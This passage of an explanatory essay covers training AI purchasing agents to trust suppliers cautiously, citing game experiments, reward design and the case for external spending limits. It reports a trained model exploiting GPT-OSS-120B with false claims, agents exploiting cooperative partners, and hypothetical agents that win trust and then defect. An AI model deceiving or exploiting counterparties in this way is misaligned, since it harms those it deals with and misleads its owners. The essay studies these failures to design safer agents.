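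In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Each player sees a private card that helps determine who values the coins more. They exchange one message and then say how many coins they want. Both do best over many rounds if they tell the truth and let the player who values the coins more take them all.

Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to teach agents to cooperate without becoming easy victims. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Let *a* be the advantage to the agent, *b* the advantage to its partner, and *S* the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, training strengthens an action in proportion to

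*a* + *βbS*

where *β* sets how much the partner counts. Suppose *β* is 1, and an action costs the agent 1 and helps its partner by 3. If the game has gone well so far, with *S* at 2, the total is −1 + 6 = 5 and the agent becomes more likely to do it. If the partner has been cheating and *S* is −2, the total is −1 − 6 = −7 and the agent becomes less likely to. The agent learns to be generous with partners who have treated it well.

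The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

| How the agent was trained | With an agent of its own kind | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| For its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| For the two players' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agent trained for total reward does very well with partners trained the same way, but a greedy partner takes 50.6 from it. The Advantage Alignment agent loses little to greedy partners. Because it is cautious, it earns 44.9 with a fully cooperative partner, compared with 49.9 for the agent trained for total reward, so it is the better choice only if more than about 36% of partners are greedy. It also takes advantage of cooperative partners, who get just 37.1, and an owner may not want its agent to treat honest suppliers that way.

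A harder test is whether a new opponent can learn to beat the agent. Piche and colleagues trained a smaller model against GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model had begun to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes just by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. An opponent trained the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

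This is the best evidence that training can teach an agent to stop after a breach, the third part of caution, without making it permanently suspicious. In one recorded game, the agent punished a greedy partner and went back to cooperating once the partner did. But training failed in two of eight runs, where the agent ended up greedy, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down completely. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, so it needs a simulation. The stakes were the same in every round, so the agent could not learn to start small.

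Training on the wrong examples could make an agent too trusting. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across four games, three of which it had never trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the games were played between copies of one model, so they can't show whether the trained version would still stop cooperating with a partner that cheats.

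Training an agent only on final results may also teach it too little. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained agents for games in which some players hide their roles. Rewarding only wins and losses didn't reliably teach the agents to work out those roles. They improved when training also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players. A buyer's agent has a similar problem, since a profitable order may have come from a supplier who is waiting to cheat on a later one. Rewarding the agent for good estimates of each supplier's honesty could help, at least in a simulation where the truth is known.

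### Learning to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents are safer if they quit selectively. They might not do so by default if their prompt never mentions quitting. The paper's baseline prompt, for example, offers only another action or a final answer at each step.

Scoring can discourage quitting as well. If a test gives one point for a finished task and zero for anything else, an agent that quits scores the same as one that is cheated, so it has nothing to lose by continuing, however suspicious the supplier seems. Scoring the agent by the money it gains or loses fixes this. Suppose the next payment is $625 and the buyer gains 10%, or $62.50, if the goods arrive. If no later orders depend on it, the agent should quit under the break-even rule when the chance of theft is above about 9%. It would be too cautious if it quit at 2% and too trusting if it continued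 at 30%. The chance of future orders raises the threshold, which is a reason not to drop a regular supplier over one doubtful delivery.

### A training setup for staged commitment

None of these methods trains an agent to choose its own stages, but they suggest how to do it:

1. A simulation creates a supplier and hides its type. It may be honest, honest but sometimes late, a cheat that steals the first payment, or a patient cheat that waits for a large one.
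2. The agent sees the supplier's messages and record. It chooses the size of the order, how many payments to divide it into and which checks to buy.
3. After each delivery or failure, the agent raises the stakes, keeps them, lowers them or quits.
4. The relationship ends after a random number of orders.
5. The agent's reward is its gains on delivered goods, minus stolen money and the cost of checks.
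6. From time to time, the program trains new cheats against the current agent and keeps some of the old ones.

The reward has no separate penalty for missed deals, because an agent that turns away an honest supplier earns nothing instead of a profit. The last step follows Piche and colleagues, who trained their agent against its own earlier versions as well as the latest one. In one of their games, agents trained without the earlier versions became greedy.

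Each part of the setup is there to prevent a bad habit.

| If the training leaves out | The agent learns to |
|---|---|
| Missed deals | Refuse everyone |
| Stolen money | Pay everything at once |
| Honest suppliers who are sometimes late | Quit at the first delay |
| Patient cheats | Trust anyone after one or two good deliveries |
| The cost of checks | Divide every order into tiny parts |
| A random end | Relax until the known last order, then refuse to pay |
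| Cheats that adapt | Recognise the training cheats and no others |

Cheats who behave honestly at first are the easiest to overlook and probably the most costly. Suppose an agent places a $100 test order with each supplier, followed by two orders of $10,000, and makes a 10% profit on every order that arrives. One supplier in five is a cheat. If every cheat steals the first payment, the agent earns an average of $1,588 per supplier, and training strongly rewards its behavior. If the cheats deliver the test order and steal the next payment, the same agent loses an average of $390 per supplier.

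Real purchase records can't easily replace the simulation. They show what the agent lost to cheats, but not what it would have earned from the suppliers it turned away, so an agent trained on them would probably become too cautious.

### How people learn to start small

People can learn part of this skill from experience. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, let 66 students choose how to divide a fixed total stake between the two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma. Both players proposed a division, and a computer picked one at random. In two sessions the students played 20 games, each with a new partner. In a third session they played 40.

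In the first six games of the shorter sessions, 36% of the students usually put the smaller stake first. By the last six games, 54% did. In the longer session the share rose from 45% to 64%. The most profitable split was about a third of the stake in the first round and two thirds in the second. On average the students moved slowly towards this split, but after 34 games more than a quarter still put the larger stake first.

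Pairs that chose their own stakes also earned about 10% more over the last ten games of the shorter sessions than pairs in earlier sessions whose stakes a computer had set. Some of that gain came from choosing better divisions. But among pairs with the same, fairly even division, those that had chosen it earned 19% more than those given it by the computer. Players seem to have learned something about their partner from a sensible proposal. Students were more likely to cooperate when they could tell that their partner had also proposed a balanced division.

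Andreoni and colleagues let players decide for themselves how small to start, which the model experiments did not test. Repeating their experiment with language models would be cheap. However, a balanced proposal may be a less useful signal among agents, because a program that learns that such proposals win trust can make one every time and then defect when the larger stake arrives.

### Learned caution or external limits

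The case for learned caution is that a fixed limit treats every supplier alike. A $625 cap slows a purchase from a firm with ten years of good deliveries as much as one from an obvious fraud, and the fraud can still take up to $625. An agent with good judgement could pay the reliable firm at once and pay the fraud nothing. It might also notice a new kind of trick that no rule covers.

However, nobody can say how often such judgement will fail. The models in these experiments behaved differently depending on the wording of a prompt or the size of the numbers, and the same training method produced a reciprocating agent in one run and a greedy one in the next. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the model in private. A limit enforced outside the agent holds even if the attacker fools the model.

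Defenders of learned caution can point out that someone has to choose the limit and that a patient cheat can operate below it. These are reasons to use learned caution and the limit together. Suppose 5% of suppliers are cheats who take a payment and send nothing, and an agent has learned to spot 60% of them. The table shows the expected loss on each $10,000 order.

| | Caution works as it did in testing | Attackers have found a way around it |
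|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200 | $500 |
| At most $625 until a delivery arrives | $12.50 | $31.25 |

The limit is worth far more than learned caution, even when that caution works. Once the limit is in place, learning to spot cheats saves only another $18.75 per order. If the agent also turns away 2% of honest suppliers, and each of those deals would have earned $1,000, it loses $19 per order, which cancels the benefit.

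An agent's judgement would be more useful if it could safely raise the limit for good suppliers, since that would save checks and weeks of delay. But this is the decision a patient cheat most wants to influence. Until agents have passed tests against such cheats, an owner can let the agent lower its own limits, but a person or a fixed rule should decide when to raise them, as with permissions.
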